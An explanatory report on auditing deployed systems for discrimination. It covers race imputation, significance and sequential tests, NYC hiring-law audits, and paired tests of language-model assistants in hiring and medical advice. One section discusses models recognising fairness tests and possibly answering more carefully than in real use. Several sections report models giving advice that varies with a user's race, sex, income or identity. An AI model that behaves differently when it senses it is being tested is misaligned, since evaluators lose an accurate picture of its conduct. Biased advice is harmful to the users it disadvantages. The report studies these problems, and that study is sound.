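The company tries to remove bias from every model, and its own researchers had found no racial gap large enough to prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues got a similar result when they pooled all the applications. The software recommended 58.3 per cent of White applicants, 56.8 per cent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 per cent of Asian applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 0.90 times the highest, well above the four-fifths threshold.

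They then tested each position separately, counting it as having adverse impact if a group's selection rate failed the four-fifths rule and the difference was statistically significant. For Black applicants, 136 of the 772 positions with enough data met both conditions. With so many comparisons, some positions would meet them by chance, so the researchers applied a correction that keeps the expected share of false findings to 5 per cent. That left 82 positions, or 10.6 per cent. For Asian applicants, 5.3 per cent of 883 positions remained after the correction.

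About 26 per cent of all applications from Black people went to positions with adverse impact against Black applicants, and about 15 per cent of applications from Asian people went to positions with adverse impact against Asian applicants. If the software had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most-selected group for each of these positions, 11,513 more applications from Black people and 29,320 more from Asian people would have passed the screening.

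These figures do not prove that any employer broke the law. The researchers could not tell whether the scores predicted good work, or whether the vendor could have built an equally useful model with a smaller gap. About 60 per cent of applicants had not reported their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect their totals to be too low as a result, because they could not count those applicants or test positions where too few people had reported their race. But if people who withhold their race tend to get different scores from those who report it, the measured gaps could be too large or too small.

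The data followed applicants from one employer to another, so the researchers could also check whether some people were rejected everywhere, which testing positions one at a time would not reveal. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4 per cent were recommended for none, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. One reason may be that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days. In an earlier experiment, economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, and rejection by every employer was about as common as would be expected from independent decisions. People repeatedly rejected by one vendor's software may share no protected trait, so this harm is not necessarily discrimination.

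### Estimating race from surname and address

Many organisations do not record race. American car lenders, for example, are generally not allowed to collect it, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity*. The regulator therefore estimates race using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG).

BISG combines two sets of census figures. One gives the racial make-up of people with each surname, and the other shows where people of each race live. Write *r* for a race, *s* for the surname and *g* for the area. The estimated probability that a person is of race *r* is

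P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*) ÷ [the sum of the same product over all races].

Suppose that 60 per cent of people with an applicant's surname are White and 40 per cent are Black, and that the applicant's area is home to 1 in 10,000 of the country's White people and 4 in 10,000 of its Black people. Multiplying the two figures for each group, and leaving out the common factor of 1/10,000, gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for White and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for Black. The applicant therefore has a 1.6/2.2, or 73 per cent, chance of being Black, compared with 40 per cent based on the surname alone.

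This calculation assumes that, within each racial group, surname and area are unrelated. That is often untrue, since relatives may live near each other and immigrants from one country may settle in the same district. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) describes an improvement proposed by Greengard and Gelman, who used state voter files to see which surnames occur in which places.

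BISG distinguishes the largest groups well. *Trends in medical debt in the United States* cites concordance statistics of 0.93 to 0.95 for White, Black, Hispanic, and Asian and Pacific Islander people. A concordance of 0.93 for Black people means that if you pick one Black person and one person of another race at random, the Black person has the higher estimated probability of being Black 93 per cent of the time. The estimates are weaker for American Indian and multiracial people. According to *Racial and ethnic disparities in workers’ compensation claims rates*, the method is not designed to assign a race to individual records.

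Auditors often assign each person to their most probable group. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, show how this can distort the measured gap between groups. In their example, 70 people from group A and 30 from group B live in a rich neighbourhood, while 30 from group A and 70 from group B live in a poor one. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. The true approval rates are 70 per cent for group A and 30 per cent for group B, a gap of 40 percentage points. An auditor who assigned everyone to the larger group in their neighbourhood would get a gap of 100 points.

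Chen and colleagues propose weighting instead. Each person in the rich neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a member of group A and 0.3 of a member of group B, and the weights are reversed in the poor neighbourhood. This gives the correct gap in their example, but it can fail badly when a lender treats neighbours differently. The second row of the table is an invented case, not from their paper, with the same two neighbourhoods.

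| Lender's decisions | True gap | Gap after assigning everyone to a group | Gap after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood, nobody in the poor one | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B in both | 20 points | 8 points | 3.2 points |

In the second case, the lender favours group A over group B everywhere, but the auditor cannot tell which neighbours belong to which group, so weighting hides most of the gap. Weighting is least reliable when an organisation treats people of different races with similar surnames and addresses differently, which is the case an auditor might most want to detect.

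According to Chen and colleagues, the regulator's use of BISG supported a $98 million fine against a car lender, and the case was controversial partly because the method appeared to overestimate disparities. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) argues that it is generally impossible to determine a disparity exactly from such clues alone.

Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez (2026), in *Imputing Race*, compared seven methods of imputing race on 267,212 small-business loans for which the borrowers had reported their race. All seven overestimated the number of White owners and underestimated the number of Black owners. Some methods understated racial gaps in who borrowed from online lenders, some overstated them, and some reversed them. The method that was best at classifying individuals was not necessarily best at measuring gaps.

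A newer method, BIRDiE, is designed to measure gaps. McCartan and Fisher report that in a test on North Carolina voters, it reduced the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84 per cent. It also did well on most of the gaps that Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez examined, but less well on those involving Asian borrowers, whose families come from many countries. If the law allows it, linking the log to another data set in which people have stated their own race avoids guessing it.

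### Telling a gap from chance

Even a fair system will rarely select two groups at exactly the same rate. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the observed selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of people in the groups, and *p* the rate for both groups together. The test that Bommasani and colleagues used calculates

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) ÷ √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)].

A value of 1.96 or more in either direction is significant at the 5 per cent level, meaning that a gap this large would appear at most about 5 per cent of the time if the true rates were equal.

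Suppose a system selects 10 per cent of group A and 8 per cent of group B. That is right at the four-fifths line. With 1,000 people in each group, *z* is only 1.56, so the difference is not significant. An auditor who wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of this size (80 per cent power) needs roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people per group. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Here the formula gives 7.84 × (0.090 + 0.0736) ÷ 0.0004, or about 3,200 people per group. With 1,000 per group, the auditor would miss the gap about two times out of three.

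The same ratio is much easier to detect when selection is more common. For rates of 50 and 40 per cent, about 385 people per group are enough, because the gap is 10 points instead of 2. An employer that hires very few of its applicants therefore needs far more data to check its software.

A large majority group cannot make up for a small minority group. Even with unlimited data on group A, an auditor would still need more than 1,400 people from group B to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between 10 and 8 per cent.

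Intersectional groups, such as Black women over 50, are smaller still. Suppose a company has 20,000 applicants, including 2,000 Black people, of whom 1,000 are women and 250 are women over 50. If the company selects 10 per cent of everyone else, it has at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap for these older Black women only if their selection rate is about 5 per cent or lower, so it could easily miss a rate of 7 per cent.

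Checking more combinations also produces more false alarms. If a city tested 72 combinations of sex, age, nationality and parental status at the 5 per cent level, it would expect three or four significant results even from a fair system. A stricter test would prevent most of these false alarms but would also miss more real gaps in small groups.

A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence of fairness. A confidence interval is more informative. For the system that selected 10 per cent of 1,000 people in group A and 8 per cent of 1,000 in group B, the 95 per cent interval runs from a gap of about 4.5 percentage points in group A's favour to one of half a point in group B's, so a serious disparity remains possible.

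### Checking a system continuously

An operator who waits for data on 3,200 people per group may let a harmful system run for months. Testing the log every month could reveal the harm sooner, but repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm. If each monthly test uses new data and has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent.

One solution is to make each test stricter than the last, for example by using significance levels of 2.5 per cent, 1.25 per cent and so on. This keeps the total chance of a false alarm below 5 per cent, but makes later problems increasingly hard to detect. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test that an auditor can check after every decision. The test is based on an imaginary gambler who suspects the system is unfair and bets on its next results.

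The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. At each step, the auditor looks at one new person from group A and one from group B. Let *a* be 1 if the system selected the person from group A and 0 if not, and let *b* be the same for group B. The wealth *W* changes according to the rule

*W*ₜ = *W*ₜ₋₁ × [1 + λₜ(*a*ₜ − *b*ₜ)].

The auditor must set the stake λ, between −1 and 1, before seeing the new results. A positive stake is a bet that the system favours group A, and a negative one is a bet that it favours group B. To limit the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, the auditor stops and declares the system unfair when the wealth reaches 1/0.05, or 20.

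Here is a short invented run with a constant stake of 0.5:

| Pair | Person from A | Person from B | Wealth multiplied by | New wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | selected | rejected | 1.5 | 1.50 |
| 2 | selected | selected | 1 | 1.50 |
| 3 | rejected | selected | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | selected | rejected | 1.5 | 1.13 |
| 5 | selected | rejected | 1.5 | 1.69 |

After five pairs, the evidence is still weak. If the system selected the person from group A and rejected the one from group B in each of the next seven pairs, the wealth would rise to 28.8 and the auditor would stop.

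If the system selects both groups at the same rate, a pair is as likely to favour one group as the other. The average multiplier is then 1, so the gambler cannot expect to profit. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth will *ever* reach 20 is at most 1 in 20, so the auditor can look as often as they like without raising the risk of a false alarm above 5 per cent.

Real disparities are usually less obvious than in this run, and a stake of 0.5 would be too high. With selection rates of 50 and 40 per cent, a gambler using that stake would tend to lose money even though the system favours group A. Chugg and colleagues use a rule that starts with a stake of zero and adjusts it after each pair based on the results so far. For selection rates of 10 and 8 per cent, a gambler who knew the best constant stake, about 0.12, would need about 2,450 pairs on average. An auditor who has to learn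 the stake would need more. The method can save time, but detecting a small gap still takes a lot of data.

The test also works if a system becomes unfair after a model update or a change in the population. In one experiment, Chugg and colleagues used a fair model for 400 steps and then replaced it with an unfair one. The betting test detected the change and kept false alarms within the limit, whereas repeated uncorrected tests raised far too many. But detection is guaranteed only if the gap persists, and a brief disparity may not raise the wealth enough to trigger an alarm.

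An operator may also want to ignore trivial differences. To test only for gaps above, say, 2 percentage points, the auditor subtracts 0.02 from the difference at each step. The auditor then uses a separate bet to test for a gap in the other direction, and each bet starts with half the money.

Any test of this kind still requires the auditor to choose the right comparison and know who belongs to each group. Checking false positive rates also requires data on outcomes, which may arrive late or not at all.

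### Looking for the cause

After finding a gap between groups, an auditor has to find out where it arises. Comparing the groups at each stage of the process can separate the software's effect from the staff's. If the software recommends men and women equally often but managers interview fewer of the women, retraining the software will not help.

Auditors also compare people with similar qualifications to see whether differences between the applicants explain the disparity. This can be misleading if one of the qualifications is a stand-in for a protected trait. If the invented employer's software rejected everyone with a career gap, an auditor who adjusts for career gaps will find no disparity, although the career gap is what puts the women at a disadvantage. An adjustment like this identifies the input responsible, and the employer then has to show that the input matters for the job.

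The record of decisions may not show why a system discriminates. Obermeyer and colleagues traced the disparity in health care to the algorithm's use of cost as its label because they could compare costs with medical records. Bommasani and colleagues had the vendor's scores and game data, but no independent evidence of how well people would have done the job. According to Stanford University (2026), the researchers do not yet know why the tools are biased.

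### What New York City's published audits revealed

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain hiring software to publish the results of an annual independent audit. The audits report selection rates by race and sex, as well as impact ratios, which are calculated by dividing each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024.

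For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The others did not necessarily break New York City's AI hiring law, because employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether it covers their software. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

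Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the published audits. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from sex alone. Each audit contains many ratios, and most were above 0.8. The law does not require employers to reach any particular figure.

The audits often made it impossible to connect a disparity with an employer's decisions. They could combine data from several employers and jobs, so a company could publish an audit that contained little or none of its own data, and 62 per cent of audits did not identify the job. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's official guidance seems to tell auditors to merge all the data, which would hide the gaps they found at pymetrics.

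The law allows auditors to use test data instead of data from real applicants when there are too few past decisions, and 16 per cent of the audit reports used it. In one case, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Such scores will tend to be similar for every group, however the software scores real applicants.

Missing data was another weakness. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rates a group could have if all the missing people belonged to it:

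selected ÷ (known + missing) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + missing) ÷ (known + missing).

Suppose an audit lists 100 people from a group, 50 of them selected, and another 40 applicants whose race is unknown. If all 40 belong to the group, its true selection rate could be anywhere from 36 per cent (50/140, if none of them were selected) to 64 per cent (90/140, if all were). If the most-selected group's rate is 50 per cent, a published impact ratio of 1.0 could really be as low as 0.71. By this method, 70 per cent of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. The researchers consider it unlikely that all the people with missing data belong to one group. When they assumed that these people had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the figure was 28 per cent.

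For software that gives scores, the law compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), who work for the audit company Holistic AI, argue in *Local Law 144* that this measure can understate bias. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, and 50 from each group score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0, but if the 20 highest scorers are all in group A and the employer interviews only them, nobody from group B gets an interview.

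### Who has found discrimination

Both operators and outsiders have found discrimination in deployed systems. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that an organisation's own staff usually have full access to its software, while outside researchers and users can often see only its inputs and outputs. Operators should therefore be best placed to find problems, as Amsterdam's staff and Amazon's engineers did. Known cases probably understate how much operators find, since companies may correct other faults without publishing them.

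Many of the best-known findings come from outsiders. Journalists found disparities in COMPAS and Smart Check, and academic researchers found them in Optum's health software and at pymetrics.

People affected by a system can also expose a problem without statistics, as they did in the Arkansas lawsuit over home care. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023 based on his own rejections, and other applicants have since joined the case, according to Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*. But one person's rejections cannot show how a system treats a whole group, and most rejected applicants never learn that software was involved.

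Outside researchers often depend on an organisation's willingness to share its records. The company pymetrics gave Bommasani and colleagues its data under an agreement that did not allow it to edit or block their findings. The researchers warn that the results may make other vendors less willing to share theirs.

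## Finding discrimination by paired tests of assistants

An audit of logged decisions can't cover an assistant's written advice, such as what salary to request or whether a stomach pain needs a doctor. The conversation seldom shows the user's race, what they did with the advice, or what the assistant would have told someone else. Testers therefore write the questions themselves and use paired tests, in which they change only one detail, such as the user's name, and compare the answers.

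### From job applications to language models

Economists developed paired tests to study employers. In an experiment published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs. Applicants with typically White names, such as Emily and Greg, got 50 per cent more callbacks than applicants with typically Black names, such as Lakisha and Jamal. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gives the gap as about 3.2 percentage points in that experiment and 1.6 points in a later one at 108 large companies.

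Assistants are easier to test than employers. A recruiter who received the same CV under two names would become suspicious, but an assistant with no memory of earlier conversations can judge it any number of times.

In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) used a typical design. Their template was a short emergency case with a gap for the patient's identity. Some versions filled the gap with a description such as "a 38-year-old Black woman", others with only a name and an age. They used two names for each combination of race and sex so one unusual name could not decide the result. They sent each version five times because assistants choose their words partly at random. Each answer had to include a pain score from 0 to 10 and a type of painkiller, which a program could read directly. When the answer is free text, such as a story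 or careers advice, a person or another language model must score it. The last step is a statistical test of whether the scores differ between groups.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a tester shows an assistant 1,000 CVs, each once with a White name and once with a Black name, and asks whether to interview the applicant.

| | Yes to the Black name | No to the Black name |
|---|---|---|
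| Yes to the White name | 560 | 40 |
| No to the White name | 20 | 380 |

The assistant says yes to 60 per cent of the White names and 58 per cent of the Black names, a gap of 2 points. In 940 pairs the name made no difference. Of the other 60, 40 favoured the White name (*b*) and 20 the Black name (*c*). If names had no effect, each of these 60 pairs would be as likely to go one way as the other. McNemar's test, which Gao and colleagues use, measures how far the split is from even:

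χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² ÷ (*b* + *c*).

Here it is 19²/60, or 6.0. Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

An auditor who found the same rates in a log of 1,000 White and 1,000 Black applicants with different CVs would get a *z* of only 0.9, far below the 1.96 needed. Pairing removes the differences between CVs, so it can reveal much smaller gaps.

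Paired tests also miss some causes of discrimination because they keep everything but the name the same. If both versions of a CV contain the same career gap, an assistant that rejects everyone with a career gap would pass the test, even though it would put women, who more often have such gaps, at a disadvantage. Testers could find that problem only by studying real applicants or by using CVs with realistic differences between groups.

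### Random variation in the answers

The 60 differing pairs do not show bias by themselves, because an assistant may also change its answer when a tester sends the same CV twice. Young and Matthews cite a test in which a medical agent changed its action in 8.7 per cent of repeats. Testers call this rate the noise floor. The evidence of bias in the worked example is that the changes favoured White names twice as often as Black names, whereas random changes should favour each about equally often.

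Noise is easier to mistake for bias when a test covers many groups. If you roll two fair dice, the higher number exceeds the lower by 1.9 on average. With six dice, the highest exceeds the lowest by 4.1. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for paired tests. If noise is normally distributed and the model treats every group alike, the gap between the highest and lowest scores across six groups still averages about 2.25 times the difference between two repeats. In an earlier draft, they had mistaken a ratio of about 2.4 for a substantial disparity.

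### Which group hiring tests favour

Gao and colleagues gave 14 language models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, the role of hiring manager. They invented 24,024 pairs of candidates for 6,006 real job advertisements. The candidates in each pair differed only in name, and the researchers asked the models for a one-word decision on each candidate. They tested the effect of sex in the same way. The table shows four of the models.

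| Model | Racial gap | Gap between the sexes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 2.12 points in favour of White names | 1.92 points in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | not significant | 5.80 points in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 points in favour of Black names | 2.12 points in favour of women |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | not significant | not significant |

GPT-3.5-turbo said yes only to the White name in 953 pairs and only to the Black name in 443. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of these gaps were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training methods first overcorrected the original bias and then moved models towards neutrality, but they did not test this explanation. GPT-3.5-turbo is also the only model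 from 2023 in their study, so the evidence for a reversal between generations depends on that one model.

The importance of a 2-point gap depends on how often an assistant recommends an interview. In the worked example, the ratio of the two rates is 0.97, which easily passes the four-fifths rule. But if that assistant screened a million Black applicants, 20,000 of them would lose an interview. If the rates were 4 and 2 per cent, the same gap would halve a Black applicant's chances. In both cases, the harm depends on whether recruiters follow the advice.

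*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found no significant gap in newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Vohra and Ravikiran sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency triage, asking for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after statistical correction. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them in side-by-side rankings. The 2026 study found no such reversal. For shortlisting, its results make an average gap of more than half a point unlikely.

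But an average can hide differences between models. Both studies included Qwen3.5-397B, which favoured Black names by about 1 point in Gao and colleagues' test. The studies also used different materials. Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 basic CVs, while Gao and colleagues matched their candidates to thousands of entry-level jobs.

Morla and colleagues found a small gap in the opposite direction from the one in the classic job experiments. They collected 7,909 decisions from four models, and White men's names scored lowest in each of the four hiring comparisons that showed a consistent effect. Although the study is about agents, every decision came from a single request, and no model used a tool or carried out a task.

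The form of the question can also reverse the result. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten bias tests on the same ten models. When forced to choose between equal candidates, the models mostly favoured women, and they picked the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions. But when the models wrote freely about people in various occupations, their texts followed gender stereotypes. A forced choice probably exaggerates a preference, because even a slight one can decide every case between equals. The same preference would change only borderline cases in yes-or-no decisions about single CVs.

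The ten tests did not agree on which models were more biased. Agreement was 0.07 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, less than the 0.12 that random rankings would average. An employer therefore cannot rely on a single test to pick the least biased model.

### When a model recognises the test

Four CVs that are identical except for names from different racial groups look like a test, and a model that recognises the test may answer more carefully than it would in real use. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave their models such sets and allowed ties, the models ranked the candidates equal every time. The researchers later asked what the request was for, and 89 per cent of the answers described it as a test of fairness or bias.

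The ties do not prove that the models were concealing a preference, because the models also tied every set in which the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and equal ranks are the obvious answer for identical CVs. The ties do not show how the models would treat candidates whose CVs differ.

The researchers therefore disguised the test by giving the four candidates CVs of different quality. Across many sets, each race appeared equally often at every level of quality and in every position, so any racial effect would still show up in the averages. When asked to state the purpose of the requests in their own words, the models now described only 2 per cent as fairness tests. When they were given a list of possible purposes instead, the figure was 70 per cent, but it was 74 per cent for sets with no racial contrast. Asking a model whether it has recognised a test can evidently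 lead it to say that it has.

A disguised test that finds no disparity might not be sensitive enough to detect one. To check, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to the triage rankings. Their method measured a disparity of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48, but could not reliably detect one of 0.10.

The rankings favored the candidate listed first, who gained an average of 0.11 places. This effect was at least comparable in size to any racial effect in the study, so a tester who always listed the White candidate first could mistake it for racial bias.

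Realistic detail in the prompts can also affect the results. Morla and colleagues cite a study by Karvonen and Marks in which instructions against bias worked in hiring prompts with little detail but failed in more realistic ones.

### Medical advice

Omar and colleagues tested nine language models on 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. According to Mount Sinai's account of the study, *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients with the same symptoms.

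The models also recommended mental-health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times more often "than clinically indicated", according to *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making* in Becker's Hospital Review. A review, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, uses the same figure to compare these patients with other groups, but only a comparison with clinical need would show that the extra assessments were unnecessary.

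*Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* reports a similar test of OpenEvidence, an assistant that draws on medical literature and that tens of thousands of American doctors use every day. In 100 emergency cases with 20 patient labels, its advice on triage, diagnostic tests and treatment was consistent, but its advice on mental-health screening varied with the label. It recommended screening in 9 per cent of responses for patients with no label, 47 per cent for Black transgender women and 78 to 87 per cent for homeless patients.

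A doctor might defend some extra screening for a group with a higher rate of mental illness. The paired test shows that the label changed the advice, but deciding whether the change was justified requires medical evidence.

Young and Matthews found no comparable effect of race or sex on pain treatment. In November 2026 they tested 17 models, some with several settings, on six cases of their own and 50 written by a clinician. None of 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction. They could rule out average differences in pain scores of more than one point on the ten-point scale. The results for opioids are less conclusive, because the smaller of their two studies could have missed differences of about 20 percentage points. In an earlier study, GPT-2 and GPT-3 had shown significant differences on the same clinician-written cases.

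These medical results may differ because the researchers varied different patient details and asked different questions. Omar and colleagues included income, housing and sexuality, while Young and Matthews varied only race and sex. The largest disparities concerned mental health, which the pain study did not cover. But Omar and colleagues also found that models sent Black patients to urgent care more often, so the choice of patient details does not explain the whole difference. Their study also appeared about a year and a half earlier, and some of the disparities may have shrunk in newer models.

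For a patient in pain, the choice of model could matter far more than race. The share of responses recommending the high opioid dose for the same White male patient ranged from 6 to 93 per cent, depending on the model and its settings. A paired test within one model would not reveal this variation, since a model that undertreats everyone equally would pass.

### What a name conveys

A name can suggest a person's age and social class as well as their race and sex. When Morla and colleagues asked models what they inferred from the names in their test, the answers about class closely followed those about race. A difference in how a model treats Emily and Lakisha could therefore be partly a reaction to perceived class.

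Evidence from human employers weakens this objection but does not remove it. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023) analysed a job-application experiment with 76 first names and found that race and sex explained nearly all the variation between names in how often employers replied. Names within the same group got similar results, which would be surprising if employers were reacting to small class differences between names. But if employers associated all the Black names with a lower class, the experiment could not separate the effect of race from that of class, though applicants with those names would be at a disadvantage either way.

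Names are also a weak signal of race for some models. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent three models 14.8 million requests for advice on health, salaries and the law. They indicated the user's race by a first name, an explicit statement, earlier conversations or dialect. When asked to identify the user's race, GPT-5.2 recognised Black users in 99 per cent of cases from an explicit statement, 9 to 36 per cent from a name and under 2 per cent from earlier conversations. If a test finds no gap between first names, it may therefore be only because the model did not connect the names with race. The models in Morla and colleagues' study identified race almost perfectly, possibly because they saw surnames too.

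Tonneau and colleagues found that different signals of a user's race indicated bias in opposite directions in eight of the nine combinations of model and topic. A tester who used only one signal would have found a racial gap in the opposite direction from the majority of signals 32 per cent of the time. The signals change more than the user's apparent race, since dialect alters the wording of the question and earlier conversations add new topics. One model never identified dialect speakers as Black, yet showed the largest differences in response to dialect.

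### How a user's name changes ChatGPT's replies

Most people use an assistant for their own purposes, not to judge job applicants. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) tested whether ChatGPT answered its users differently depending on their names. The researchers worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and studied six of the company's models. ChatGPT can store a user's name, and at the time it had a name available in about 15 per cent of chats.

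"First-Person Fairness in Chatbots" generated replies to the first message of a real conversation under different user names, then had another model, GPT-4o, compare the replies. One public example asked for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suggesting teaching projects to a woman and engineering projects to a man would count as a harmful stereotype.

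But a single pair of replies is weak evidence. If both sexes had an even chance of either kind of project, a quarter of the pairs would still match the stereotype and another quarter would reverse it. The researchers therefore subtracted the share of reversed pairs from the share of stereotypical ones, which gives zero if names have no effect.

In random English chats, this net rate for gender was below 0.1 per cent for every model. It was higher in stories, at above 2 per cent for GPT-3.5-turbo and below 1 per cent for the newer models. The researchers found no significant difference in the quality of replies by sex or race. At a net rate of 0.1 per cent, a million pairs of replies would include 1,000 more stereotypical pairs than reversed ones. That could reinforce stereotypes among hundreds of millions of users, although a stereotype in a story does less harm than a rejected job application.

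The researchers used GPT-4o as the scorer. When they told it which reply was for which group, it labelled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the groups. They solved this by not telling it which reply was for which group and having it choose the reply a stereotype would assign to each. They also showed it every pair in both orders.

The researchers then compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of human raters. The correlation was 0.86 for gender, 0.67 for comparisons of Black and White names, and 0.34 for comparisons of Hispanic and White names. GPT-4o's low ratings for racial bias are therefore less certain than its ratings for gender bias. Other companies' models were not better raters overall, although one of Meta's reached 0.69 for Hispanic names.

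### Studying real conversations in private

A provider can find out what people ask its assistant, but reading their conversations would invade their privacy. Eloundou and colleagues used 1.1 million English prompts from ChatGPT Plus subscribers, taken only from data they were permitted to analyze this way. Software removed personal details, and a model sorted the prompts into 66 tasks and scored the new replies, so people had to read less of the private text. The researchers published only totals and general descriptions, such as "debug code", after checking that these revealed nothing about individuals. The human raters saw conversations from two public collections instead.

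The provider can also examine versions of a model that the public never uses. Eloundou and colleagues found that, on a selection of tasks, gender bias was roughly 3 to 12 times smaller after the final stage of training than before it. An outsider who tests only the finished product cannot tell which stage of training introduced or reduced a bias. Vadlamani and colleagues note that regulators and hired auditors sometimes get partial access, for example to documentation or logs.

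Even with access to real conversations, changing the name tests only one way an assistant might treat people differently. The researchers replayed only the first message, because a different reply could have led the user to write something else next. They also kept the user's wording, so they could not detect prejudice against a dialect or worse answers to people with limited English.

Outside researchers cannot repeat the study exactly because its prompts are private. They can run a similar test with public prompts, since OpenAI published the instructions that pass a user's written profile to the model. But they cannot exactly reproduce ChatGPT's memory feature, the other way it stores names. In OpenAI's tests, harmful stereotypes were about twice as common when the name came from memory, so an outside test based on written profiles could underestimate the bias.

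## Changing the goal, the formula or the delivery of a running system

After a finding of discrimination, the people responsible for a system have to decide what to change. The right choice depends on the cause.

| What people can change | Cause it addresses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The label | The system predicts something that understates one group's needs or merits | Researchers added illness to the cost label of Optum's health software |
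| The training data | The records are unrepresentative or contain biased decisions | Amsterdam reweighted Smart Check's past cases |
| The formula (its inputs and their weights) | An input distorts one group's scores | American hospitals removed race from estimates of kidney function |
| The threshold | The scores are sound, but the cut-off doesn't suit the current population | Amsterdam could have raised Smart Check's threshold before the live pilot |
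| A rule applied to the outputs | The results are skewed, and the developers can't or won't rebuild the model behind them | Meta adjusts bids for housing advertisements |
| The use | Staff follow the advice unevenly, or the score doesn't measure what they need | A hospital could keep a cost forecast for budgeting and choose patients another way |
| Whether the system runs at all | No available change makes it good enough | Amsterdam shelved Smart Check |

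A correction aimed at the wrong cause can do harm. Coots and colleagues give an example from lung cancer screening, where doctors recommend a scan if a patient's estimated risk is above 2 per cent. At that level, the expected benefits of a scan roughly equal its drawbacks, such as needless biopsies. In data from a screening trial, 74 per cent of Black people were above that threshold, compared with 62 per cent of White, 36 per cent of Hispanic and 35 per cent of Asian people.

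Someone who took these differences for discrimination could set separate thresholds so that 62 per cent of every group got a scan. The thresholds would be about 2.6 per cent for Black people and 1.2 per cent for Asian and Hispanic people. A Black person with a risk of 2.3 per cent would lose a scan that would probably help, and an Asian person with a risk of 1.5 per cent would get one that would probably do more harm than good. This argument assumes the risk estimates are accurate for every group. If a biased label had made the estimates too low for Black people, the remedy would be a better label.

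Researchers have measured the results of two American corrections that affected large numbers of people. Meta changed how it delivers housing advertisements, and the organ transplant system removed race from a medical formula.

### How housing advertisements reached a skewed audience

In 2016, ProPublica reported that Facebook (now Meta) let housing advertisers exclude African Americans from their audiences. The company promised to catch illegal advertisements, but a year later ProPublica found that advertisers could still do this. In 2019, the company settled a lawsuit by civil-rights groups and agreed to limit the targeting options for housing, job and credit advertisements.

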